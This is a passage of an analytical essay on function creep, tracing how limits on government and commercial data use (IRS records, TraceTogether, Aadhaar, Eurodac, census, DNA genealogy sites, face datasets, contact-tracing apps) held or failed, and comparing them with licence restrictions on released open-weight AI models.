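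Kollar-Kotelly's order restrained only the IRS. On 5 February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts, Indira Talwani, barred ICE and its parent department from viewing, copying or acting on the addresses ICE already had. ICE could use the data for criminal investigations but not for civil enforcement, which covers most deportation. Shaw (2026), in *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*, reports Talwani's finding that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of separating the two. The First Circuit heard the government's appeal in October. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

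The IRS's promise to immigrants therefore failed completely. ICE may lawfully obtain the address of someone it is investigating. But the tedious conditions on how ICE must request addresses did hold, and they were enough to stop bulk transfers.

### Singapore's contact-tracing data

In March 2020, Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app that helped health officials find people who had been near a Covid-19 patient. Phones running the app used Bluetooth to record which other users were close by. The app kept these records encrypted on the phone and deleted them after 25 days. The health ministry received them only if the user tested positive.

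Vivian Balakrishnan, the responsible minister, promised Parliament on 5 June 2020 that TraceTogether data "is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). A government annex, Smart Nation Singapore's *Digital tools for effective contact tracing*, repeated the promise. Neither statement changed the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. The police used that power to request TraceTogether data after a murder in May 2020.

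The public learned in January 2021 that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) applied to the app. Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." He defended police access to the data, arguing that the police can also obtain confidential bank and phone records, and that it would be unreasonable to put any class of data out of reach when lives were at stake. The argument is respectable, but he had promised something different. A Singaporean quoted in CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* said that people felt cheated rather than watched.

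Three days later the government acknowledged its error and promised legislation, in Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). Parliament passed it in February under an urgent procedure. The ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) sets out the terms. Public agencies could use the data only for contact tracing, except that the police could use it to investigate seven categories of serious offence:

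- terrorism
- killing, or causing life-threatening injury
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosives, firearms or dangerous weapons
- escape from custody by someone likely to harm others

The limits applied regardless of any other written law, so another law could no longer override the promise, as had happened before. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The police also needed approval from the Criminal Investigation Department for each request. Desmond Tan (2021), the junior minister who explained the police's side of the law to Parliament, said in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the agencies holding the data had to refuse requests about any crime outside the permitted categories.

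Some members of Parliament immediately asked Tan to add molestation and crimes against vulnerable people to the list. He agreed that the data would help to solve such crimes but refused, so the limit held. In April 2022 Tan's senior minister, K. Shanmugam, told Parliament that the police had made no request since the murder case (*Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, 2022). This is the government's own account, but giving Parliament a false answer would have been risky.

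The share of residents using the app or its portable token rose from 78% in early January 2021 to more than 80% by February. This does not show whether people forgave the broken promise, because the government was planning to require the app or token for entry to workplaces and schools, and migrant workers already had to use one.

The law also required the government to delete the data once it no longer needed the system. *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, reports that the government had done so by 1 February 2024, with one exception. The police will keep the data from the murder case indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction years later. Tan had told Parliament, however, that the request produced nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

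With the data gone, the government proposed repealing the 2021 limits. The health minister, Ong Ye Kung, argued in Parliament that the limits would be obsolete by the next pandemic and that the government would pass new ones "if necessary" (Ong, 2024). Singaporeans may then have to rely on a minister's promise again, at least at first.

### India's Aadhaar

India launched Aadhaar in 2009 to reduce welfare money that did not reach its intended recipients. Each person receives a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and eye scans, which officials can check before paying a benefit. In 2016 Parliament gave the system a legal basis with a law whose full title refers to the targeted delivery of subsidies, benefits and services.

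The limit was weak from the start. That law described Aadhaar as a welfare system, but section 57 let any company or person use it to establish someone's identity "for any purpose". Private firms had an interest in doing so, because a bank or phone company that can check a fingerprint against a national database doesn't have to collect and verify paper documents.

Opponents challenged the law as a breach of the constitutional right to privacy. On 26 September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of it but ended private use under section 57. The majority opinion, written by Justice A.K. Sikri, found that the section interfered disproportionately with privacy, according to Scroll.in's *IT ministry notifies rules allowing private entities to carry out Aadhaar authentication* (2025). The Hindu's *Highlights of the Aadhaar verdict* (2018) reports that the judges also struck down a provision for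 sharing data in the interest of national security. They also ruled that individuals could complain about the theft of Aadhaar data, which until then only the government could do, according to Firstpost's *Aadhaar verdict live updates* (2018).

People disagreed about what the Court had decided. In *Why the SC ruling on ‘Private Players’ use of Aadhaar*, the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT argued from the operative wording that the Court had not struck down section 57 and that some private use could continue. The uncertainty was convenient for firms that had already built their sign-up systems on Aadhaar.

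On 2 January 2019, a little over three months after the judgment, the government introduced a bill to change the Aadhaar law. PRS Legislative Research's *The Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2018* lists the telegraph and money-laundering laws among those the bill would also change. Those two laws govern how phone companies and banks identify their customers. The lower house passed the bill two days later, according to SFLC.in's *What has been changed in the Aadhaar Amendment Bill?* (2019). The government then put the changes into force by ordinance, a temporary law that the executive can make while Parliament is not sitting. The lower house debated and passed a replacement bill that summer. Banks and phone companies could again use Aadhaar for customers who agreed to it.

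The largest reopening came on 31 January 2025, when India's Ministry of Electronics & IT announced rules allowing private companies to use Aadhaar to provide services "in the public interest". Its *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) mentions online shopping, travel, tourism, hospitality and health. Prasanna S, a lawyer who had challenged Aadhaar in the Supreme Court, said the rules attempted "to virtually re-legislate what was struck down". The ministry said the purpose was to make people's lives easier, which would cover nearly any business.

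A limit survived, though it is much looser than the Court's. A company must apply to a ministry and describe its intended use. The authority that runs Aadhaar examines the application, and the IT ministry decides. A hotel chain can get permission this way, which the 2018 judgment appeared to rule out. An approved company sends in a customer's details for checking and does not receive a copy of the database, so the authority can later cut it off.

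### Eurodac

The EU built Eurodac, a fingerprint database, to determine which member state should examine an asylum application. It began operating in January 2003. If a person applied in Germany and their fingerprints matched a set taken in Greece, the German authorities could see that Greece might be responsible for the application. An EU regulation legally limited the system to this task.

Police forces and interior ministries saw that Eurodac's large collection of fingerprints might also identify suspects. In 2012, while legislators were considering police access, the EU's data-protection supervisor, Peter Hustinx, objected that already having the data was not a reason to use it for something else. The EU approved police access in 2013, and national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, could search the database from July 2015.

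Under the 2013 regulation, police could search the database only in a specific case involving terrorism or another serious crime. They first had to search their own fingerprint databases, and a separate authority had to verify that they met the conditions.

The EU replaced that regulation in 2024 as part of a wider reform of asylum law, and the new system started on 12 June 2026, according to *New Eurodac* (2026), a video from eu-LISA, the agency that runs it. Eurodac had held mainly fingerprints, but it now also holds facial images, names, dates of birth, nationalities and copies of identity documents. The Council of the EU's *Eurodac database* states that authorities must collect biometric data from everyone aged six or over, and that the rules for people under temporary protection, such as war refugees protected as a group, will apply from 12 June 2029. According to eu-LISA's *New Eurodac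 enters operation*, the agency has also connected Eurodac to a matching service shared with other EU identity systems.

UODO, Poland's data-protection authority, says Eurodac has changed from a system for allocating asylum applications into a broader tool of migration policy. Police still have access, under conditions set out in several articles of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024). According to Poland's interior ministry, as reported in Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU*, authorised police may use the database to identify offenders, suspects and victims of crime.

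Nobody broke the law in this history. Elected legislators debated and published every extension, so on a strict reading of Koops's definition this was not function creep. But the people whose fingerprints are in Eurodac could not vote for those legislators, and they cannot refuse fingerprinting and still claim asylum in the ordinary way. Public debate is a weaker safeguard when the people affected have no part in it. The conditions on each police search, which the legislators wrote when they opened the database to police, did hold.

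### The American census

The oldest of the five promises concerns the census. In 1910 President William Howard Taft proclaimed that people's answers would have nothing to do with taxation, military service or law enforcement, and that nobody could be harmed by giving them. Congress later wrote the promise into law. By the 1940 census, only sworn employees of the Census Bureau could examine individual answers, and the bureau could not publish anything that identified a person.

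After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Army planned to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. The Census Bureau quickly gave it counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, in some cities block by block. Confidentiality law did not forbid sharing these counts because they contained no names, but they showed the Army where Japanese Americans lived. A rule that protects only individual records does not prevent this kind of harm, because statistics about a group can be used against its members without identifying any of them.

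Congress then loosened the rule on individual records. The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 allowed the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the bureau, to give census answers to other agencies for use in the war. For decades the bureau said that it had never disclosed names. In 2007 William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, who study the history of official statistics, published documents showing that it had. In 1943 the Secret Service asked for information on Japanese Americans in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied the details of 79 people within about a week.

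The wartime power lapsed in 1947, and confidentiality returned. Congress restated it in 1954 in Title 13 of the US Code, which still governs the census. Employees swear an oath for life, and one who discloses an answer can now face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The protection has since survived attempts to get round it. In 1980 FBI agents came to a census office in Colorado Springs with a search warrant but left without the confidential forms. In 2010 the Justice Department confirmed that the Patriot Act, the counter-terrorism law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, did not override Title 13.

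After the September 11 attacks, the US Census Bureau gave homeland security officials counts of Arab Americans by postcode. This was still legal, and the figures came from data that anyone could obtain. The bureau tightened its procedures for such requests after the press reported the disclosures in 2004.

### Promise, statute and court order

Officials' promises failed first, whether or not they were sincere. Balakrishnan seems to have believed what he told Parliament, and the IRS had followed its own reading of the law for years, but neither could cancel powers that legislators had given to other agencies. Singapore's police already had powers under the Criminal Procedure Code, and ICE already had an exception in the tax code that nobody had used in this way. A limit that depends on one agency's interpretation of a statute lasts until another part of the government wants the data enough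 to adopt its own interpretation.

Statutes did better, though their detailed requirements mattered more than their general principles. The government overcame Section 6103's general rule of confidentiality by citing an exception, but it could not meet the requirement to supply an address and name the officials on each case. If a proper request took an official ten minutes, 1.28 million of them would take one person more than a hundred years of full-time work. The same requirement would barely slow someone hunting a single fugitive. Conditions like this allow the occasional use that legislators had in mind but make mass use impractical, even when officials sincerely believe that the mass use is justified.

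A legislature can change a statute that restricts how data is used. Congress suspended census confidentiality less than four months after Pearl Harbor. The EU rewrote Eurodac's purpose twice, and India's government introduced a bill to get round a constitutional judgment little more than three months after the ruling. Such changes are at least public, so opponents can fight them and people can decide what to tell the state afterwards. Japanese Americans could not take the change into account, because they had answered the 1940 census before Congress changed the rules.

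A court can issue an order only after someone sues, and that person must have standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome. The government argued that the immigrant groups had no standing. Edwards disagreed because one group, Somos Un Pueblo Unido, had members who filed tax returns while under deportation orders and could expect ICE to use their addresses. The government is making a similar argument in Massachusetts, where it calls the fear of mistaken identity "speculative". People also cannot sue over a transfer they don't know about, and the transfer of the 1943 list of 79 people stayed secret for more than sixty years.

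The tax cases also show a problem of timing. The groups that sued before the transfer lost because the judge had only the agreement to review, and it was lawful. The plaintiffs who challenged the procedure won, but only after ICE had the addresses. An agency that writes a lawful agreement and then departs from it will usually have done so before a court can stop it.

Penalties are useful because they deter the employee who would carry out the disclosure, and who has less to gain from it than a minister does. But the threat of prosecution under section 6103 did not stop the summer transfer. The penalty applies to wilful disclosure, and staff who follow a procedure their superiors have approved can say that they thought it was legal. That excuse became harder to make in September, when the D.C. Circuit warned that the IRS was "on notice twice over" and that its staff faced "steep civil and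 criminal consequences".

In every case where a limit held, a custodian could refuse to release the data. Kollar-Kotelly could enforce section 6103 with an order to a single agency, which had to notify the court before disclosing anything more. Singapore's health ministry could refuse a police request about a burglary, and the census office in Colorado Springs could keep its forms from the FBI. India's authority can still reject a company's application. A custodian does not protect the data if it wants to cooperate, as the Census Bureau did in 1942, or if it replaces its own checks with a program that accepts any five digits. But a court or legislature can give a custodian orders and later check its records to see whether it obeyed.

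The same legal tools are much weaker once the data has left the custodian. Talwani could not rely on the IRS to control addresses that ICE had already held for about six months. She had to order ICE to police itself, and she barred both criminal and civil uses because she doubted that ICE could keep them apart. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the harm from an unlawful disclosure would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy". Judges can order an agency to delete a file, but they cannot make an officer forget an address, and undoing a deportation is harder than forbidding one. Similarly, restoring census confidentiality in 1947 could not recall the counts that the army had used five years earlier to find and remove Japanese American families.

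## Genetic databases, face datasets and contact-tracing apps

A court could order the IRS to stop releasing addresses because the IRS still held the records and a statute bound it. Developers of open-weight models usually have neither control of the released copies nor a statute that binds users, so they must rely on their licence terms. Genealogy websites have also relied on their terms to limit what the police do with users' DNA, and computer scientists have published face datasets that they could not later withdraw. In Germany, two contact-tracing apps operated at the same time, and one of them never collected the records that the police might want.

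### Police searches of DNA sites

Companies such as 23andMe and Ancestry sell DNA tests to people curious about their origins. EFF's *Forensic Genetic Genealogy Searches* (2023), a guide for defence lawyers, divides genealogy sites into closed and open ones. On closed sites, including 23andMe's and Ancestry's, the company controls how much customers can see of one another's data. On open sites, such as GEDmatch, FamilyTreeDNA and MyHeritage, users can compare their genetic data with everyone else's.

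The police can search an open site much as any user would. A laboratory turns DNA from a crime scene into the kind of profile that customers upload, and the site lists people who share stretches of that DNA. Investigators then build family trees from these relatives until they reach someone who could have committed the crime. That person doesn't need to have used the site, because a cousin's profile may be enough.

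GEDmatch became famous in April 2018, when it helped police in California find a suspect in the Golden State Killer case, a series of murders and rapes from the 1970s and 1980s. According to CNN's *How a Utah assault case upended the cutting-edge DNA website*, GEDmatch's terms assured users that the police would use their data only to solve murders and rapes. Within about a year, the site made an exception for police in Utah who were investigating a violent assault. Parabon NanoLabs, a company that carries out these searches, had first turned them down because the crime was neither rape nor murder. A detective then contacted GEDmatch, whose owners gave Parabon permission, and the police arrested a teenager.

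The Legal Genealogist's *GEDmatch can no longer be trusted* quotes the owners' explanation that police had "made a compelling argument" that the attacker could be a serious danger. Users learned of the exception only through court papers. Parabon had followed the terms because it had its own business to protect, but the terms failed when GEDmatch's owners waived them. Promises like this are hard to keep because people who ask for an exception usually have a sympathetic case.

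After an outcry, GEDmatch changed its rules on 18 May 2019. Science News' *Genealogy companies could struggle to keep clients’ data from police* reports that the site excluded every account from police searches unless the user opted in. The site also added manslaughter, robbery and aggravated assault to the crimes police could use it to investigate. PBS's *Use of online DNA databases by law enforcement leads to backlash* reports that the opt-in rule cut the number of profiles available to police by 95%, with just over 50,000 users opting in at first. Later that year, 185,000 of the site's 1.3 million users had opted in, according to The Independent.

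An opt-in setting is stronger than a written term because the software leaves out everyone who has not agreed. But GEDmatch could still search all the profiles itself. In July 2019 Michael Fields, an Orlando detective looking for a serial rapist, asked a Florida judge for a warrant to search the whole database, including users who had not opted in. The judge signed it, and GEDmatch complied within 24 hours. Science News' *Why a warrant to search GEDmatch’s genetic data has sparked privacy concerns* called the decision the first of its kind and reported fears that judges would approve similar searches of 23andMe and AncestryDNA. In Fox 35 Orlando's *Orlando police granted first-ever genealogy website warrant*, Fields said that everything in police work "starts out free or easy" and ends up needing a subpoena or a warrant.

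### The Idaho murders

In a later case, investigators searched two genealogy sites against their terms and without a warrant. In November 2022 someone stabbed four University of Idaho students to death and left a knife sheath with DNA on it. *Order on Defendant's Motion to Suppress Re* (2025), from Idaho's Fourth Judicial District Court, describes what followed. The police found no match in the national DNA database, so they hired a private laboratory, Othram, and told it to search only genealogy sites that allowed police searches. KRDO's *New details emerge in the case against Bryan Kohberger* (2025) reports a genetic genealogist's testimony that the only sizeable ones were FamilyTreeDNA and GEDmatch Pro, a separate GEDmatch database for police. Othram found four brothers who were weak matches, and one of them refused to give a DNA sample.

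The FBI took over on 10 December, made a much larger profile from the same DNA and uploaded it to several sites, including MyHeritage and the ordinary GEDmatch database, both of which barred police searches. Nine days later it gave the Idaho police the name of Bryan Kohberger, a doctoral student. They treated it as a tip and confirmed it with standard DNA tests. Kohberger later pleaded guilty (SANS Institute, *Inside the Idaho Murders*). The order does not identify the site that produced the match, and the FBI also had a better profile than Othram, so it is unclear whether the forbidden searches were needed to identify him.

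The FBI apparently also went against a Justice Department policy. The Star's *To identify suspect in Idaho killings, FBI used restricted consumer DNA data* (2025) reports that the policy limited investigators to sites that give users "explicit notice" of possible police searches. Kohberger's lawyers asked Judge Steven Hippler to exclude all evidence that resulted from the FBI's searches.

Hippler refused, writing that a breach of a site's terms might allow the site, or perhaps its users, to sue the FBI but did not raise a constitutional issue. The Justice Department's policy was, by its own terms, internal guidance and created no enforceable rights. Kohberger's relatives had shared their DNA with hundreds of thousands of strangers, which in Hippler's view ended any constitutional protection for it, even on a site that excluded the police. He added that if the public wanted to restrict such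 searches, that was a matter for the legislature. A trial court's ruling does not settle the law, but Hippler cited a Minnesota court that had reached the same conclusion about MyHeritage.

Kohberger was badly placed to complain about the searches because he had no contract with either site. The relatives who had uploaded their DNA did have contracts, but they would have had to find out about the searches and then sue the federal government. Someone harmed by the misuse of an AI model is in a similar position to Kohberger, since they are rarely a party to its licence.

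Careful companies followed the terms. Parabon turned down the Utah case, and Othram kept to the sites its client named. But the terms did not stop an agency that wanted the data badly, could reach it through a page open to any customer, and risked at most a civil lawsuit, and licences for open-weight models have the same weakness.

### Face datasets after their withdrawal

Researchers train and test face-recognition software on large collections of pictures. Two of the best known were Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus. The terms of both ruled out commercial use. In April 2019, after an investigation criticised how their creators gathered the pictures and what others did with them, both datasets were removed from their official websites.

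Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), studied what happened after the two datasets were withdrawn. They listed 54 datasets for recognising faces or people and chose these two as the most cited of those withdrawn. They added Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was the most cited of all and still available. They then collected papers that cited the three datasets or their derivatives, meaning datasets and trained models that others had made from them. Peng read a sample of 946 papers and recorded whether each used the data. For the two withdrawn datasets, the sample covered about a fifth of the citing papers.

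| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Papers in the sample that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Copies of the original still available | on two file-sharing and archive sites | none found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
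| Online repositories still offering trained models | 20 | none found |

If the sample was typical, papers published in 2020 contained about 275 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC. Some of the researchers may have started work before the datasets were withdrawn, but the papers came out at least eight months later. An earlier post by the same team, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, many of them at leading conferences.

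Duke's withdrawal was the more successful of the two, since Peng and his colleagues could not find the original videos. But it made little difference, because researchers mostly used derivatives. One derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of cropped pictures for testing whether software can recognise the same person in footage from different cameras. Its makers could apparently produce it automatically from the original files, and researchers used it much more often than the original dataset.

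The withdrawals were also unclear. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which does not suggest that anyone should stop using it. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research-ethics rules, but not through an official channel. The study therefore does not show how researchers would have responded to a plain request to stop. It also shows that deleting a web page can make matters worse. MS-Celeb-1M's licence, which prohibited passing on the data, was on the same website, so it was no longer officially available even though copies of the pictures were still in circulation.

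### Derivatives and ignored licences

Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets, 21 of which made a new application possible. One added face masks to the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that developers could test software on people who had covered their faces during the pandemic. Critics argue that such software violates the privacy of people who want to hide their faces. Seven derivatives added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". Every derivative reused pictures that somebody else had gathered, which took much less work than building a dataset from scratch.

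Peng and colleagues also found 21 repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft had limited the data to non-commercial research, but only three repositories kept that limit, and the other 18 used licences that allowed commercial use. It isn't clear whether those 18 broke Microsoft's terms, because its licence did not specify whether it covered models trained on the pictures.

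Peng and colleagues found 14 posts on discussion sites about whether companies could use models trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use. One person replied that more or less everyone assumes the licences don't apply to such models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and it cannot show how common the practice is. A company plainly breaks the licence if it trains a model on restricted pictures in order to sell it, but if it downloads a model somebody else trained on them, it gets the same benefit and can say that it never touched the data.

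DukeMTMC's ban on commercial use also did not cover police forces or armies, since they are not commercial users. A licence that lists forbidden uses, such as surveillance, can close this gap if its wording covers governments. But the drafter has to foresee the use, and the history of Labeled Faces in the Wild shows how hard that can be.

The creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild released it in 2007 as a test for research software. In 2010, the best program in its least restricted test was right 84.5% of the time, which was too poor for most products. By 2021 the best score was 99.9%, and companies were advertising their results. Only three of the 38 results added to the dataset's website before 2014 were for commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019, twelve years after the release, the creators posted a notice that nobody should use the test to conclude that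 a commercial product was fit for use, but it had no legal force. The dataset gradually became a sales tool as companies posted scores just as researchers had always done, which is close to what Koops means by function creep.

Peng and colleagues want creators to look after a dataset for as long as people use it. Creators would clearly announce a withdrawal wherever copies exist, update the terms as new uses appear and, for riskier data, review each access request individually. Conferences would require authors to state which datasets they used and certify that they had followed the terms. This could work on academics, who need to publish, but it would not reach a company selling cameras to a police force. Peng and colleagues expressly exclude malicious users and people outside research from their proposals.

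Withdrawing a dataset after release therefore mainly informs people who are willing to heed the withdrawal. It can also stop new users from getting the data from its creators, which matters most soon after publication, before others have made copies and derivatives. A developer that withdraws a published model could expect much the same.

### What a contact-tracing app leaves behind

In 2020 Apple and Google built a system called exposure notification into their phones, which health authorities could use in their own tracing apps, such as Germany's federal Corona-Warn-App. Each phone broadcast a random code over Bluetooth, changed it every few minutes, and stored the codes it received from nearby phones. A user who tested positive could choose to upload the keys that had generated their codes. Other phones downloaded these keys, compared them with the codes they had stored, and warned their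 owners if there was a match.

The phones did the matching, so no central record existed of who had been near whom. Police could have obtained only random keys from the health office's server, uploaded by people who had reported an infection, without names or places. A seized phone would have held codes that meant little without the other phones' keys. Singapore's TraceTogether also kept its records on phones, but the health ministry could read them once a user handed them over, so storing data on phones is not enough by itself to prevent other uses.

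This design also limited the health authorities. In a May 2021 letter published by FragDenStaat (2021), the government of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate explained that the Corona-Warn-App collected no personal contact details and did not involve the health offices, so they could not use it to trace anyone. The offices wanted names and phone numbers so that staff could call people. The state therefore also used Luca, a private app that replaced the paper lists on which restaurants had to record their guests.

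Users of the Luca app entered their name, address and phone number, then scanned a code when they arrived at a restaurant and checked out when they left. Luca stored these details encrypted on a central server. Landessportbund Hessen's *FAQ luca-App*, a guide for sports clubs, told users that not even the company could read them. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), both the health office and the restaurant had to consent before a guest list could be unlocked. Federal law also barred authorities from using the data for anything except tracing infections.

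One expert in *Luca-App*, a Science Media Center briefing for journalists, was sceptical. He quoted a saying that pigs gather wherever there is a trough, and pointed out that the Bavarian police had already used paper guest lists for unrelated investigations in 2020.

### The Mainz case

On the night of 29 November 2021, a man suffered a fatal head injury outside a restaurant in Mainz, Germany. To find witnesses, the police asked the local health office, with prosecutors' approval, for the restaurant's visitor records from the contact-tracing app Luca. The office obtained the records from the app's operator and gave them to the police. *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) cites reports that the office simulated an infection at the restaurant to obtain them.

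The state's data-protection commissioner, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, investigated. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (2023), records that the health office sent the police a spreadsheet with the details of 48 people. Early news reports mentioned only 21, the number of paper forms that officers took from the restaurant at the same time.

Luca's encryption worked as its makers had promised. They told DW that they often received police requests and routinely refused them. But health offices had to be able to read the lists, so the police needed only to persuade one office. The system was meant to give access only after an infection, and if the reports are right, the health office could pretend that one had occurred.

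The legal limit was no firmer. LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), a press release, reports that the authorities involved had admitted that the disclosure was not allowed. Prosecutors also apologised, according to The Local. Two months later, however, the state's justice minister told its parliament that the prosecutor-general in Koblenz, who supervises the Mainz prosecutors, had found the access lawful. The minister's statement, published by the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2022), also covers other cases in which the police had used paper lists. The prosecutor-general approved three of these because the crimes were serious, and objected only to one in which a guest had insulted a waitress. The data-protection commissioner disagreed about the Mainz case and lodged a formal objection with the ministry,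 because the statute expressly banned other uses and made no exception for serious crimes.

Luca was still better than paper guest lists, which an officer could pick up from the counter. Of the cases that the prosecutor-general reviewed, only the Mainz one involved the app, and Bavaria's police knew of none, according to the Bayerischer Landtag. But the minister's main reassurance was that the state had cancelled its contract with Luca, restaurants no longer had to record their guests, and there would soon be no lists left to misuse.

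From the start, the Corona-Warn-App kept no guest lists, so no waiver by its operators, warrant or pretended infection could have produced one. Filtering a model's training data follows the same principle, though less securely. Such limits also prevent exceptions for good reasons, such as finding the witnesses to a man's death. They cover only the systems they are built into. Rhineland-Palatinate, for example, already had an app that could not name anyone when it signed a contract for another that identified its users.

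## How released models differ from databases

The history of databases seems to support a short argument about AI models:

- People find new uses for any system that is useful beyond its original purpose.
- Promises to rule out those uses give way once somebody powerful wants one of them.
- Released models are useful for a great many things, and their developers make such promises.
- The restrictions on released models will therefore give way too.

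Developers do make such promises. Henderson and Lemley report that when the US government asked about open-weight models in 2024, Meta cited the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibits. The other steps in the argument are less certain, and it omits several differences between a model and a database. Some of these differences make a restriction harder to keep, and others make a breach less harmful.

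### Repurposing as the normal case

Kornweitz would make a stronger claim about new uses, because he regards repurposing as the normal operation of algorithmic systems. In one of the essay's examples, a company installs a system to control which workers can enter its grounds, then uses it to track attendance or check that people are wearing masks.

Kornweitz also argues that a possible new use of data can do harm before anyone puts the data to that use. The UN's World Food Programme keeps biometric data about people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government might think they were supplying data to the Americans. According to the World Food Programme, Palantir had no access to the database. The workers were in danger even though the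 software was doing nothing new.

Koops's definition offers a reply because it does not depend on how often creep happens. Unnoticed changes of kind could make up a few repurposings or most of them. Koops values the label because it draws attention to such a change and the need to debate it, which it can't do if every repurposing is creep.

Kornweitz describes a study led by Ziad Obermeyer as a use of function creep, because the researchers used software that scored patients' health risks for a purpose its makers had not intended. They found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because it used past spending as a measure of need. But the researchers worked openly and published their results, so the study was not function creep by Koops's definition. The Syrian case doesn't meet that definition either, and there the definition looks too narrow, because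 the workers had good reason to want a debate before anything changed.

Some limits can hold even if Kornweitz is right that repurposing is normal. Armies and police forces have had reasons to want American census answers for more than a century, but as far as anyone knows, the Census Bureau has kept individual answers from them since 1947.

### What a general-purpose model is for

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early survey of large general-purpose models, applied the term "function creep" to uses beyond the "originally foreseen purposes". Those purposes are hard to identify for a general-purpose model. IBM's catalogue of risks, *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), treats a vague description of a model's intended use as a risk in itself, because the dangers depend on how people use the model.

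Developers more often explain what a model is not for. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), a study of model documentation, counted 87 discussions of out-of-scope uses. About 53% concerned critical tasks, a category that included producing factually correct text. The study compares ignoring these warnings to the "off-label" use of medicines, in which a doctor prescribes a drug for a condition regulators have not approved it for. But a medicine's label lists the approved conditions, while a general-purpose model usually comes only with a list of exclusions, so most of its uses are neither approved nor ruled out.

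"Creep" is often the wrong word for the repurposing of released models, because it suggests a gradual, unnoticed change. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) points out that the model card for CLIP, which matches pictures with text, puts surveillance out of scope, although the model learned enough about faces for people to use it that way. Someone who used CLIP to watch a crowd would be doing something its developers had foreseen and warned against.

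The term "function creep" suits narrow models better, such as a hypothetical depression detector that moves from a hospital to an insurer's hotline. It also suits systems built from general models. Weights process no data until somebody runs them, but a hospital that builds an appointment assistant on Llama gives that assistant a specific function. If managers later search its conversations to find out which receptionists are slow, the assistant's function has crept, regardless of what Llama was meant for. The history of databases is a good guide to such systems because the hospital controls the assistant, as an operator controls a database, and can refuse the managers.

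### Pressure needs somebody to press

The claim that promises give way to pressure assumes that someone is able to abandon them. In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), Judge Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced how this happened at the IRS. In February 2025 ICE asked for the addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and other details of about 700,000 people, and the IRS refused. In June ICE asked about more than 7 million people, its "full alien population". An ICE official explained that "the primary goal" was to enrich ICE's own data, and the IRS refused again.

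Within a week ICE returned with its request for 1.28 million addresses. Officials at the Treasury, which oversees the IRS, told staff to bypass the official whose approval they had been waiting for and ask another, who approved the request the same day. The IRS gave in only after refusing twice, and a judge could read its emails.

People can put a released model to a forbidden use without asking anyone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a host's powers, such as monitoring use and cancelling accounts, do not extend to downloaded copies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists wider access and easier customisation among the distinctive properties of open models. The properties that make these models valuable therefore also leave nobody to enforce their restrictions.

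Developers also cannot recall copies of a released model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual malicious users. But anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it or upload it elsewhere, as happened with the withdrawn face datasets. If the developer fixes a fault, only people who choose to install the fix receive it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls releases "one-directional" because a company that keeps a model private can still publish it later, but cannot reverse a release.

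According to the same framework, one remaining obstacle is that the largest models need expensive hardware and expertise, which concentrates the danger of misuse among well-resourced actors. Others may have to rent the hardware, and the rental company could refuse a customer if it knew what they were doing. This obstacle doesn't exist for models that run on a laptop.

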